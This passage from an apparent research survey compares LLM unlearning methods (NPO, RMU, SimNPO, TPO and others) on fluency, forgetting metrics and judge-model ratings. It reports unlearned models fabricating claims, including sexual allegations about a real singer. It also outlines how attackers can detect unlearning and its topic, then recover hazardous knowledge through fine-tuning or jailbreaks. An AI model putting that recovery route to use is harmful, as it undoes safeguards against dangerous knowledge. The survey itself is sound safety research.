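The original and retrained models are both intact, yet their fluency scores differ by about 0.03, so smaller gaps mean little. TPO and PALU are about as fluent as NPO, and SimNPO is more fluent than TPO and PALU on Llama-2. Choosing tokens clearly improved fluency only when compared with flattening the whole answer, raising it from 0.48 to 0.81 on Llama-2. On Llama-3.1, PALU had better forget quality than NPO (0.92 against 0.63) and slightly higher model utility.

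### Facts that no single token holds

When a fact spans several tokens, a method may not need to suppress them all. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) edits models that have memorized e-mail addresses, web addresses and social security numbers. It targets only the two rarest tokens in each secret, because an attacker has to recover the complete sequence. It finds the internal units that most strongly promote those tokens and changes them until the tokens rank far down the list of candidates.

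After Ashuach and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B, it still completed 82% of the social security numbers it was meant to keep, compared with 6% after NPO with a KL penalty. For web addresses, NPO kept more, 51% compared with 31%. Every method was given the same two target tokens, so these results don't show whether selecting tokens is better than suppressing the whole sequence. Ashuach and colleagues checked for side effects with the retained secrets, MMLU and GSM8K, none of which directly measure the quality of the writing.

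A social security number is useless with two tokens missing, but part of a name or address may still identify someone. If PALU suppresses only "September" in "September 26, 1965", a user who supplies the month may still get the rest of the date, because the forget loss doesn't apply to the later tokens. Training on "I don't know" has a similar weakness after the first word.

Hazardous knowledge is harder still, since a dangerous procedure can consist entirely of common words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling may not work on material like WMDP, where the knowledge lies in how words are combined. For WMDP, ASU trained the model to match the smoothed copy's activations at layer 7 instead of its predictions. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 64.3% to 32.1%, about the same as with RMU, and its MMLU accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 57.0% for RMU. Both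 tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure how well the model writes.

### Wrong labels

If the labeller mistakes an ordinary word for a factual one, training suppresses a word that the sentence needs. If it mistakes a fact for ordinary text, TPO's second loss term trains the model to keep the fact.

DistilBERT is prone to the second mistake because it judges words by how predictable they are. It may well guess "fiction" after "the genre of historical", and would then label "fiction" as a function word even though it is part of Montenegro's genre. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on ten TOFU authors, methods using GPT-4o's labels achieved better forgetting than those using DistilBERT's, and most also preserved more utility.

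GPT-4o's labels vary as well. Zhou and colleagues gave it the same instructions three times for the 40 questions about two TOFU authors. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of words marked in both by the number marked in at least one. The results were 0.87 to 0.91, so roughly one marked word in ten depended on the run. This overlap doesn't show that the labels are correct, because GPT-4o could make the same mistake in every run.

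Even good labels don't help every model. On Llama-3.2-3B, restricting NPO to the words GPT-4o labeled as factual lowered forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02 and raised utility only from 0.00 to 0.02.

### Verbatim passages

Separating factual tokens from function tokens doesn't work when the aim is to stop a model from reproducing a book. For example, a novel might contain the line "She closed the door and walked down to the river." Every word is ordinary, and the model has to unlearn their order. If a labeller marks "the", "door" and "and" as function words, TPO trains the model to write them after the same preceding words as in the book, which helps it reproduce the line.

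Zhou and colleagues tested TPO on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. They had to use DistilBERT's labels because a single book passage in the forget set is about 175,000 words long, more than GPT-4o can process at once. Without a retain loss, TPO's utility fell to 0 on both sets, as it did for gradient ascent and NPO. The table shows the news results with a retain loss. Overlap measures how closely the model's continuation of a forgotten article matches the real one.

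| Model | Overlap with forgotten articles | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Retrained model | 19.8 | 55.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| SimNPO | 35.3 | 45.8 |
| TPO | 29.4 | 43.7 |

TPO left more of the articles in place than the retrained model would have. NPO, with an overlap of 0, appears to have removed them completely, but its text was probably broken. An overlap of 0 means that its continuations shared essentially no words with the originals, and two ordinary English passages on the same subject would normally share at least "the" and "of".

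ASU's overlap on the news articles was 8 to 9, also below the retrained model's score of about 20 in that experiment. Its utility was 46 to 52, compared with 56. Its continuations could be readable prose that differs from the articles, or they could be partly incoherent. Neither set of MUSE experiments includes a fluency measure that would distinguish the two.

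## How people and judge models rate each method family

Several of the comparisons above have no fluency score, and every automatic measure misses some kind of broken text. The alternative is to read the answers, but few unlearning papers use human readers. Most rely on a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, because it can read thousands of answers cheaply.

### Who rates, and with what instructions

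The scales differ from paper to paper, and so do the questions the raters answer.

| Source | Rater | Scale | What the rater scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReLearn* | Three volunteers | 1 to 5 | Forgetting, relevance, fluency |
| *ReLearn* | GPT-4o | 1 to 5 | Relevance, fluency |
| Li and colleagues, on the squeezing effect | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 to 5 | Naturalness, difference from the original answer |
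| Entesari and colleagues | A judge model | 0 to 10 | Fluency, removal of the forgotten facts, accuracy on other questions |
| Peleg and colleagues | A judge model, checked by 14 people | Categories | Whether the answer is gibberish |

The three volunteers did not know which model had written which answer. Their rubric gives a fluency score of 1 to an incoherent answer with serious errors of grammar and structure, 3 to an understandable answer with small errors, and 5 to a precise and very readable one. *ReLearn* does not report how many answers they rated or how often they agreed.

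GPT-4o is given a question and several models' answers under neutral labels, and it scores each answer for fluency and relevance. A clumsy answer may therefore look worse next to a good one than it would alone. In the instructions' worked example, a wrong list of ingredients for a Margherita pizza gets 5 for fluency and 1 for relevance. The fluency score therefore doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, as a test for degenerate text requires.

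The relevance score is less neutral than the fluency scores. Its instructions describe a good answer as one that acknowledges the themes of the question "without necessarily providing a precise or fully detailed response", which closely resembles the vague answers that the paper's method learns to write. A made-up address is closer to what a retrained model would produce, but it could get the same 1 as the wrong pizza. The fluency scores are therefore the better basis for comparing methods.

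### The ratings on forget prompts

The volunteers rated three unlearned models and, apparently, the intact one:

| Model | Forgetting | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| NPO | 4.82 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| ReLearn | 4.30 | about 4.7 | 4.90 |

The scores in the first row are suspiciously round, and the rubric for forgetting starts at 1, so the experimenters may have filled in the scores without collecting ratings. The test had only three raters, but the fluency gap between ReLearn and the other two methods is almost four points on a five-point scale, so more raters would hardly change that result. More raters would matter for closer comparisons, such as between a vague answer and a refusal, which this test did not include.

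GPT-4o rated every variant in the paper. In the table below, "selective" means training changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set.

| Fluency on forget prompts (1 to 5) | Llama-2, KnowUnDo | Llama-2, TOFU | Gemma-2, KnowUnDo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.90 | 4.88 | 4.95 |
| GA, retain training | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| GA, retain training, selective | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
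| GA, KL penalty | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| GA, KL penalty, selective | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| NPO, retain training | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| NPO, retain training, selective | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 4.65 | 3.76 | 2.03 |
| NPO, KL penalty, selective | 1.01 | 3.72 | 1.51 |
| ReLearn | 4.94 | 4.76 | 4.87 |

GPT-4o's average score for gradient ascent was at most 1.20 for every model, dataset and retain term tested. Its averages for NPO ranged from 1.01 to 4.65. If GPT-4o had given only 1s and 5s, an average of 4.65 would mean that about 9% of the answers were broken, and an average of 3.76 would mean that about 31% were.

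The "NPO" text that the volunteers rated apparently came from the selective variant with retain training, which the paper uses for its further analyses. GPT-4o gave that variant 1.11 on KnowUnDo, close to the volunteers' 1.18. No one rated the variant that scored 4.65, so the volunteers' low score does not apply to NPO in general.

### Several families under one protocol

*ReLearn* left out methods that act on a model's activations. Entesari and colleagues included RMU, the main such method, among the six they scored for making models forget 20 TOFU authors. Their fluency score combines results on forget prompts and other prompts.

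After gradient difference, the Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B models gave blank answers to forget prompts, but their average fluency scores across forget and other prompts were 7.3 and 6.8 out of 10. If a blank answer scores 0, forget prompts can make up at most 27% of the average. A 25% share is plausible because TOFU has three other sets of questions. The last column of the table uses 25% and assumes that answers to the other prompts stayed as fluent as before unlearning.

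| Llama 3.1 8B | Forget score | Fluency, all prompts | Estimated fluency, forget prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Retrained model | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Gradient difference | 10 | 7.3 | about 0 |
| NPO | 8.3 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| SimNPO | 4.6 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| RMU | 9.9 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Constrained flattening of the logits | 10 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| Preference for a refusal | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.4 |

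These estimates are rough. A refusal is a well-formed sentence and should score near 10, so 6.4 suggests that either the judge gives refusals lower scores or some answers to other prompts got worse too. The judge may also have given blank answers some credit, in which case the share of forget prompts could be larger and the damage smaller. With equal shares, RMU would score about 6 and the flattening method 5.5, so the order of the methods would be the same.

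A method can look fluent because it has changed the model little, and this may partly explain SimNPO's high score. The models still knew much of what they should have lost after SimNPO. On the four models that Entesari and colleagues tested, its forget scores were between 1.8 and 5.9, compared with about 7.6 for the retrained models. The same may be true of gradient difference in their ratings on the MUSE news articles. It lowered the fluency of Llama-2-7B only from 9.1 to 8.8, but its forget score was 4.3, compared with 6.9 for the retrained model.

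RMU and NPO come out differently in a larger comparison. Fan and colleagues sorted twelve methods into three families and applied them to Llama-3 8B Instruct to remove biosecurity knowledge:

- five that push predictions away from the original model's, including gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO;
- four that disturb activations, including RMU;
- three that train toward a refusal or a similar answer, including ELM.

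They concluded that the first family often damages a model's ability to generate text and that the second preserves it better. The activation methods did best overall on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, and the refusal methods came second. However, Entesari and colleagues gave RMU a lower fluency score than NPO on three of four models.

The two results are consistent once forget prompts are considered separately from unrelated ones. The study of twelve methods did not rate fluency. It measured writing ability with instructions and school maths problems unrelated to biosecurity, and its one published pair of answers to a forget prompt was nonsense from both RMU and NPO. In the ratings by Entesari and colleagues, RMU also kept more of the retained knowledge than NPO on all four models. RMU seems to do most of its damage on forget prompts, while NPO seems to do milder damage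 across a wider range of prompts. This fits Peleg and colleagues' test, in which RMU answered all ten questions about the word "Challenger" with gibberish and NPO rarely did.

The twelve-method study also found differences among refusal methods. Preference training toward a refusal left scores on instructions and maths close to the original model's. "I don't know" training with answer preservation did much worse, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to a loss that enforces the refusal too strictly. Peleg and colleagues found an even larger difference on forget prompts, where the judge classified most of JensUn's answers as gibberish and almost none of JensUn++'s.

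The third shared protocol is OpenUnlearning, whose utility score combines model utility with the gibberish classifier's rating of answers to forget prompts. Li and colleagues used it on the same task as its developers, forgetting 20 TOFU authors with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Dividing their scores by the original model's 0.71 makes them roughly comparable with the published ones:

| Method | Dorna and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
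|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gradient difference | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Results for SimNPO and gradient difference hardly differ between the two papers. NPO is far ahead of RMU in one and level with it in the other, although both papers used the same software, task and model size. Tuning is the likely cause. In the second paper, RMU barely damaged an eight-billion-parameter model, whose utility was 0.73 before unlearning and 0.72 after. A ranking of NPO and RMU from any single paper is therefore weak evidence.

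### Does NPO write fluently?

*Negative Preference Optimization* contains fluent sample answers from models that had forgotten TOFU authors, and *ReLearn* contains some of the worst ratings on its scale for the same method. The training setups were quite different:

| NPO experiment | Retain term | Learning rate | Epochs | Answers to forget prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Negative Preference Optimization*, Llama-2, TOFU | Retain training | 0.00001 | 10 | Fluent samples, no score |
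| *ReLearn*, Llama-2, TOFU | Retain training | 0.0003 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Same | KL penalty | 0.0001 | 5 | 3.76 |
| *ReLearn*, Llama-2, KnowUnDo | Retain training | 0.00001 | 10 | 1.12 |
| Same | KL penalty | 0.000005 | 10 | 4.65 |
| *ReLearn*, Gemma-2, KnowUnDo | Retain training | 0.0003 | 10 | 1.85 |
| Same | KL penalty | 0.0003 | 10 | 2.03 |

On TOFU, the first *ReLearn* run used a learning rate 30 times that of the original experiment. It also made about 250 updates, compared with about 125, by going through 400 questions five times in batches of eight. These numbers somewhat overstate the difference because the *ReLearn* run used LoRA, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA usually needs higher learning rates than ordinary training.

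The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because on KnowUnDo the model broke at the original rate and number of epochs. Training on groups of eight questions gave four times as many updates per epoch as batches of 32 would have. KnowUnDo may also be a harder test, since the facts to forget and the facts to keep concern the same invented people. The value of $\beta$, which sets how soon NPO's updates weaken, could matter too, but the published settings don't include it.

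All the fluent NPO models in *ReLearn* used the KL penalty, but this doesn't show that the penalty made them fluent. The original experiment produced fluent samples with retain training, and no two of the later Llama-2 runs differ only in the retain term, because the plain KL variants always had a learning rate two or three times lower. On Gemma-2, where the rates were equal, the penalty raised fluency only from 1.85 to 2.03. The penalty may help at a moderate learning rate but be too weak at a high one.

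The fluent variants also forgot less. NPO with the KL penalty made Llama-2 lose 80% of the targeted facts on KnowUnDo and 68% on TOFU, while NPO with retain training removed at least 95% on both. The experimenters tried four learning rates for each baseline and kept the one with the best balance of forgetting, retention and Linguistic Score. Gibberish counts as successful forgetting under their measure, which could have favoured learning rates too high for fluent text.

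Other groups have rated NPO higher. Entesari and colleagues gave it a mixed fluency of 9.0 to 9.4 out of 10 on their four models, each trained with an equally weighted retain loss. Even if forget prompts made up only a quarter of that average, the answers to them would score about 7 to 8. Zhai and colleagues' NPO models also got classifier scores within about 0.08 of the retrained models' scores. On balance, the evidence suggests that mildly trained NPO models can forget TOFU authors and still write mostly readable answers, as NPO's developers claimed. NPO does not prevent stronger training from degrading the answers, which can become as bad as those from gradient ascent.

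Readable NPO answers can also still contain the information the model was meant to forget. Li and colleagues got the answer that an author "mainly writes in English" from one model, which would score high on naturalness and low on difference from the original answer. They introduced the two scores partly to catch this combination.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

People and judge models agree well on obvious cases. *ReLearn* doesn't specify which dataset the answers its volunteers rated came from, but if it was KnowUnDo, GPT-4o's fluency scores were within 0.07 points of theirs for all three unlearned models. In Peleg and colleagues' check, people hardly ever disagreed with the judge. But the volunteers' ratings for the three models were all close to 1 or 5, and Peleg and colleagues mainly checked whether an answer was gibberish. Neither comparison shows how judges treat the middle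 of the scale, where an answer starts well and decays or a good sentence contains a stray "at at". NPO's score of 3.76 on TOFU falls in this range.

Automatic measures agree with the ratings only some of the time. For Llama-2 on KnowUnDo, the Linguistic Score fully separates the three models that GPT-4o rated above 4.6, which score 0.09 or more, from the seven it rated near 1, which score 0.03 or less. On TOFU it does not separate good models from bad ones, because NPO with a KL penalty, rated 3.76, scores only about two billionths due to its enormous average perplexity, while the gradient-ascent models, rated about 1.03, score 0.02.

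Entesari and colleagues found that the usual automatic scores for forgetting and retention broadly agreed with their judge, and concluded that these scores are still useful. That agreement doesn't extend to writing quality. On all three Llama models, their own method had the highest model utility of the six methods but the lowest or second-lowest fluency. On the 8B model, utility rose above the original model's, from 0.63 to 0.73, while the mixed fluency fell from 9.9 to 7.7.

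Their automatic forget score also failed on blank answers. It gave gradient difference 0 on the two larger models because one of its three parts was close to zero, while the judge gave the same models a forget score of 10. Li and colleagues found the opposite problem with a long run of "always". The standard measures of probability, wording overlap and truth ratio all scored it as perfect forgetting, although any reader would have rejected it.

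Most of these ratings come from developers of new methods, who have a stake in the result and usually choose the judge, write its instructions and tune the competing methods. ReLearn got the best fluency scores in its own paper. The two methods proposed by Li and colleagues also got the best ratings in their paper, which reports them only in a chart. Entesari and colleagues reported low fluency for their own method, which is more convincing because it goes against their interest.

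### The families compared

The table combines the ratings with the automatic scores and sample answers from earlier sections. "Severity" refers to answers to forget prompts only.

| Family | Usual form of damage | Severity | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and gradient difference | One word or symbol repeated, or blank answers; sometimes random tokens | Severe in most ratings: 1.0 to 1.2 out of 5 | *ReLearn*, Entesari and colleagues, Yao and colleagues |
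| NPO | Loops after strong training; wrong or reworded answers after mild training | Anything from slight to severe: 1.0 to 4.7 out of 5 | *ReLearn*, Entesari and colleagues, Li and colleagues |
| SimNPO | Occasional repetition | Slight, but often with incomplete forgetting | Entesari and colleagues, Tang and Khanna |
| RMU | Nonsense, or fluent inventions | Slight to severe, depending on model and settings | Entesari and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, Gu and colleagues |
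| Flattened predictions over the whole answer | Incoherent or repetitive text | Probably severe | Entesari and colleagues, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* |
| Replacement answers | Vague sentences or refusals; loops when the target is only "No idea" | Slight, 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for ReLearn; severe for JensUn | *ReLearn*, Peleg and colleagues |
| Suppression of factual tokens only | Little visible damage | Slight by the classifier, without ratings by readers | Zhai and colleagues |

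The bottom row has the weakest support. The main comparisons for these methods rely on the gibberish classifier and token entropy, neither of which takes the question into account. A method that suppresses two words in a sentence is also the most likely to produce half-broken answers, and nobody has checked the judges on such answers. A suitable test would have people rate answers to the same forget questions from TPO, PALU, NPO and a retrained model, with each method tuned to forget equally well by someone other than its developers.

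## Whether a broken answer counts as forgetting

The volunteers who rated answers for *ReLearn* gave gradient ascent almost the lowest possible score for fluency and almost the highest for forgetting. The two scores are consistent if forgetting only means that the fact no longer appears in the answer. Researchers disagree about whether it should mean more, and the definition they choose affects which methods look successful.

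### What researchers accept as an answer

Yao and colleagues take the most permissive view. They argue that a developer who can't afford examples of good answers should first stop the harmful ones, because a single bad answer among hundreds can destroy a user's trust. They therefore accept "nonsensical strings or responses unrelated to prompts". They also prefer no answer to a wrong one, and criticize Eldan and Russinovich's model, which was meant to forget Harry Potter, because it might describe him as an actor or a writer.

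According to *Negative Preference Optimization*, gibberish "may be tolerable" if the only aim is to block undesirable content, but not if the unlearned model should imitate a retrained one. The paper says the same of models that answer commonsense questions with "I don't know". If the aim is to imitate a retrained model, a fluent wrong answer to a forget prompt is a good result, because a retrained model would probably write one too.

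More recent papers set stricter standards. Li and colleagues warn that a user who gets the word "always" repeated over and over will doubt the whole model, so they want fluent, logical answers whatever the content. Gu and colleagues want the model to say that it doesn't know. They call an answer dishonest if the model reconstructs the forgotten knowledge, invents a substitute, or refuses at first but answers when asked again.

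Peleg and colleagues call both gibberish and harmful fabrications "unacceptable from an ethical and legal perspective", though they cite no law. A fluent fabrication about a real person can do more harm than gibberish. When asked about an event in the life of a well-known singer, one of the paper's forget topics, two of the unlearned models replied with unrelated sexual allegations.

The three standards therefore rank the possible answers differently:

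| Answer to a forget prompt | Stopping harmful output | Matching a retrained model | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop or random tokens | Acceptable | Failure | Failure |
| Fluent invention | Worse than no answer | Success, if a retrained model would also invent | Failure |
| Refusal | Better than required | Success, if a retrained model would also refuse | Success, if the knowledge is gone and the refusal is stable |

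The case for accepting gibberish depends on good answers taking too much compute to train, and they now take much less. JensUn++ and ReVa train a model to refuse. Gu and colleagues needed only about six minutes on two GPUs for ReVa, compared with 211 minutes for "I don't know" training with answer preservation, so even a developer with little money can now aim for a readable refusal.

Both sides also appeal to users' trust. Yao et al. think a harmful answer destroys it, while Li et al. and Gu et al. worry about broken or inconsistent answers. Neither side supports its claim with a user study.

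### Which scores reward broken text

Broken text does well when forgetting is measured by word overlap with the true answer, where lower is better. When Li and colleagues asked about the jobs of Takashi Nakamura's parents, the model's run of "always" got the best possible score, 0.00. The NPO answer that still revealed an author's language scored only 0.20, because the wording had changed.

Suppose a third model gave the original two-sentence answer about Nakamura's parents but changed their jobs from mechanic and florist to baker and nurse. It would reveal nothing true about their work and still share 23 of the 25 words, an overlap of 0.92. Ranked from lowest overlap to highest, the loop comes first, the leak second and this harmless invention last.

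*ReLearn*'s forgetting rate avoids part of this problem because it would count the invented jobs as forgetting. But it would also count an answer that loops on the same text, which is how NPO with retain training got a near-perfect rate with barely readable answers.

Tang and Khanna call their own forget score "blind to output usability". At each CLReg strength they tested, they searched the answers to all 400 forget questions for refusal phrases and found none, so refusals can't explain the low overlap with the true answers. They conclude that the model degenerates instead of refusing to answer, and that changing this would require training it toward refusals.

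Forget quality is usually low after a collapse, as it was with gradient ascent in *Negative Preference Optimization*. This is probably because the metric depends on ratios of probabilities. Suppose a collapsed model gives the true answer an average log-probability of −25 per token and the false answers −20. Both are extremely unlikely, but the false answers are about 150 times as likely per token. In a retrained model, the ratio would be close to 1.

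Word overlap and forget quality can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. Tang and Khanna compared six existing methods for making Llama-3.1-8B forget TOFU authors. RMU had the lowest overlap with the true answers, 0.04, and the worst forget quality, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. SimNPO had the highest overlap, 0.40, and the best forget quality, about 4 × 10⁻⁶. All six methods scored far below the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05.

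PrivLeak, a privacy score from the MUSE benchmark, also penalizes excessive forgetting. It uses a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. If AUC measures how well the attack separates the forget set from text the model never saw, then

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

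A value of 0 matches the retrained model. A negative value suggests that the model has forgotten too little, and a positive one that it has forgotten too much. On MUSE's news articles, gradient difference scored −88%. Adding CLReg at its default strength moved the score to almost +100%, and the score crossed zero at a strength between 0.1 and 0.3. An unlearned model can therefore be distinguishable from a retrained one because the forgotten text is too unfamiliar to it, as well as because it still retains the text.

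A damaged model can score well even on a test for refusals. Gu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, always in last place. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or related methods, including NPO, chose it far more often than other models did. They chose the last option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California" instead. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" in 19% of cases and the weather sentence, when that was used instead, in 18%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model had been avoiding the first four positions, which the original test would have counted as admitting ignorance.

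Refusals in free-form answers can be superficial too. After Gu and colleagues trained an RMU model to say "I don't know", it refused 63% of the questions when asked each one once. When asked each question twice, it refused only 26% of them both times.

### What broken text gives away

Gibberish also tells an observer that someone has altered the model. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, measured how easily a classifier can detect this. They used NPO and RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. For each model, they then trained a classifier to tell answers of the original version from answers of the unlearned one:

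1. Both versions answer the same kinds of question, half from WMDP and half from MMLU, which has nothing to do with the forget set.
2. An existing language model turns each answer into a vector.
3. A small neural network learns to predict from the vector which version wrote the answer.
4. The experimenters test it on new questions from both sources and on ordinary chat prompts.

An accuracy of 50% would be guessing. For NPO, the classifier reached 99 to 100% on Zephyr-7B in every test, including the prompts unrelated to the forget set. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the damage that NPO does to answers on all topics. RMU was harder to detect:

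| Model after RMU | Accuracy on WMDP answers | Accuracy on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% |

On ordinary chat prompts, detection accuracy for the three larger models was between 65% and 87%, so the paper's main reported figure of over 90% on unrelated prompts doesn't hold for every RMU model when the classifier has only text. Detection was nearly perfect when the classifier used the model's internal activations just before the logits, which anyone can obtain if the model's weights are public.

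Unlearning can be detected even when the model's text is readable. After RMU, Yi-34B answered a question about plague with nonsense such as "Answer Answer Answer", but its MMLU answers were coherent, and their perplexity, scored by GPT-2, looked the same as that of the original model's answers. The classifier still identified 96% of them correctly.

Combining many answers makes a weak signal more reliable. Suppose the classifier's 54% accuracy on Zephyr-7B reflects a real difference and is the same for both versions, and that its errors are independent. A majority vote over 1,001 answers would then be right about 99% of the time.

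The experiment makes detection easier than it may be in practice, because the classifier is trained on answers from both the original and the unlearned model, and an outsider may have only one of them. Classifiers trained on one model's activations often reached 75% to 99% accuracy on other models, but the one trained on Llama-3.1-8B was close to chance on the other three. The classifier also only has to choose between two versions, so its accuracy doesn't show that it could tell unlearning from ordinary fine-tuning.

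Chen and colleagues worry about detection because the knowledge often remains in the model. An attacker who knows which public models have undergone unlearning can concentrate on those and use further training or jailbreaks to recover the knowledge. The attacker may also be able to identify the forgotten topic. Using the entropy of the predictions and similar statistics, Chen and colleagues could tell with more than 70% accuracy whether a prompt belonged to that topic. This was easiest with NPO models because their predictions were abnormally certain.

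This objection also applies to refusals. A model that answers questions about thousands of minor writers but refuses to discuss one of them reveals that something is different about that writer.

### What privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge require

When the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, the answer must give no usable help, even under attack. A repetitive loop meets this requirement, but a model retrained without the hazardous data might not, because it could work out part of a dangerous procedure from general biology. WMDP also has no retrained model to imitate, so Tang and Khanna use the 25% accuracy of random guessing as a substitute.

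Most people who ask about biology or medicine have harmless reasons, and a refusal serves them best because it tells them that the model can't help. A fluent false answer may be worse for them than gibberish, since an invented drug description, like the one an RMU model gave for Vioxx, could mislead a patient.

When the goal of unlearning is to protect copyright, the model must not reproduce the protected wording. In their Harry Potter experiment, Yao and colleagues counted a leak when the overlap between a model's continuation and the book passed a threshold. Llama 2's leak rate fell from 81% to 0% after gradient ascent, so by this test its broken text counts as complete success.

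A fluent continuation with a different plot would also pass, and it would be more useful to a reader and reveal less. If a model prints "Harry Harry Harry" only for passages from one novel, that suggests its developer removed the novel, and so that the model had learned from it.

When the goal is privacy, the answer must not disclose the fact, and it should not make false claims about a real person. Ideally, it also wouldn't reveal that the person asked for something to be removed. Looping text fails the last condition, and an invented answer fails the second. A refusal meets all three only if the model refuses in the same way when asked about people who don't appear in its training data.

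The closest thing to a common standard is that the model should answer as if it had never learned the material. Asked about a private person, it would ideally give an honest "I don't know", and given a passage from a novel, it would write a different continuation from the original. Broken text fails this standard in both cases. For hazardous knowledge, the answer must also not help an attacker, because a model that never saw the material might still guess well.

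TOFU makes it look harder than it may be for an unlearned model to be honest and also match the retrained model. The two goals conflict there because the retrained model invents most of its answers to forget questions. It probably does so because training on 180 other biographies taught it to answer every question about an author. A model that already declines questions about unknown people could meet both goals.

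An experimenter could test this without a retrained model by asking about equal numbers of forgotten people and invented people who appear in no training data, then having a classifier try to tell the two sets of answers apart. If the model produced loops for every forgotten person and no invented ones, the classifier would always be right. If the model refused 95% of the questions about forgotten people but only 30% of those about invented ones, a classifier that guessed "forgotten" after every refusal and "invented" otherwise would be right 82.5% of the time. If the model refused both groups at the same rate and in the same words, refusals would not help the classifier.
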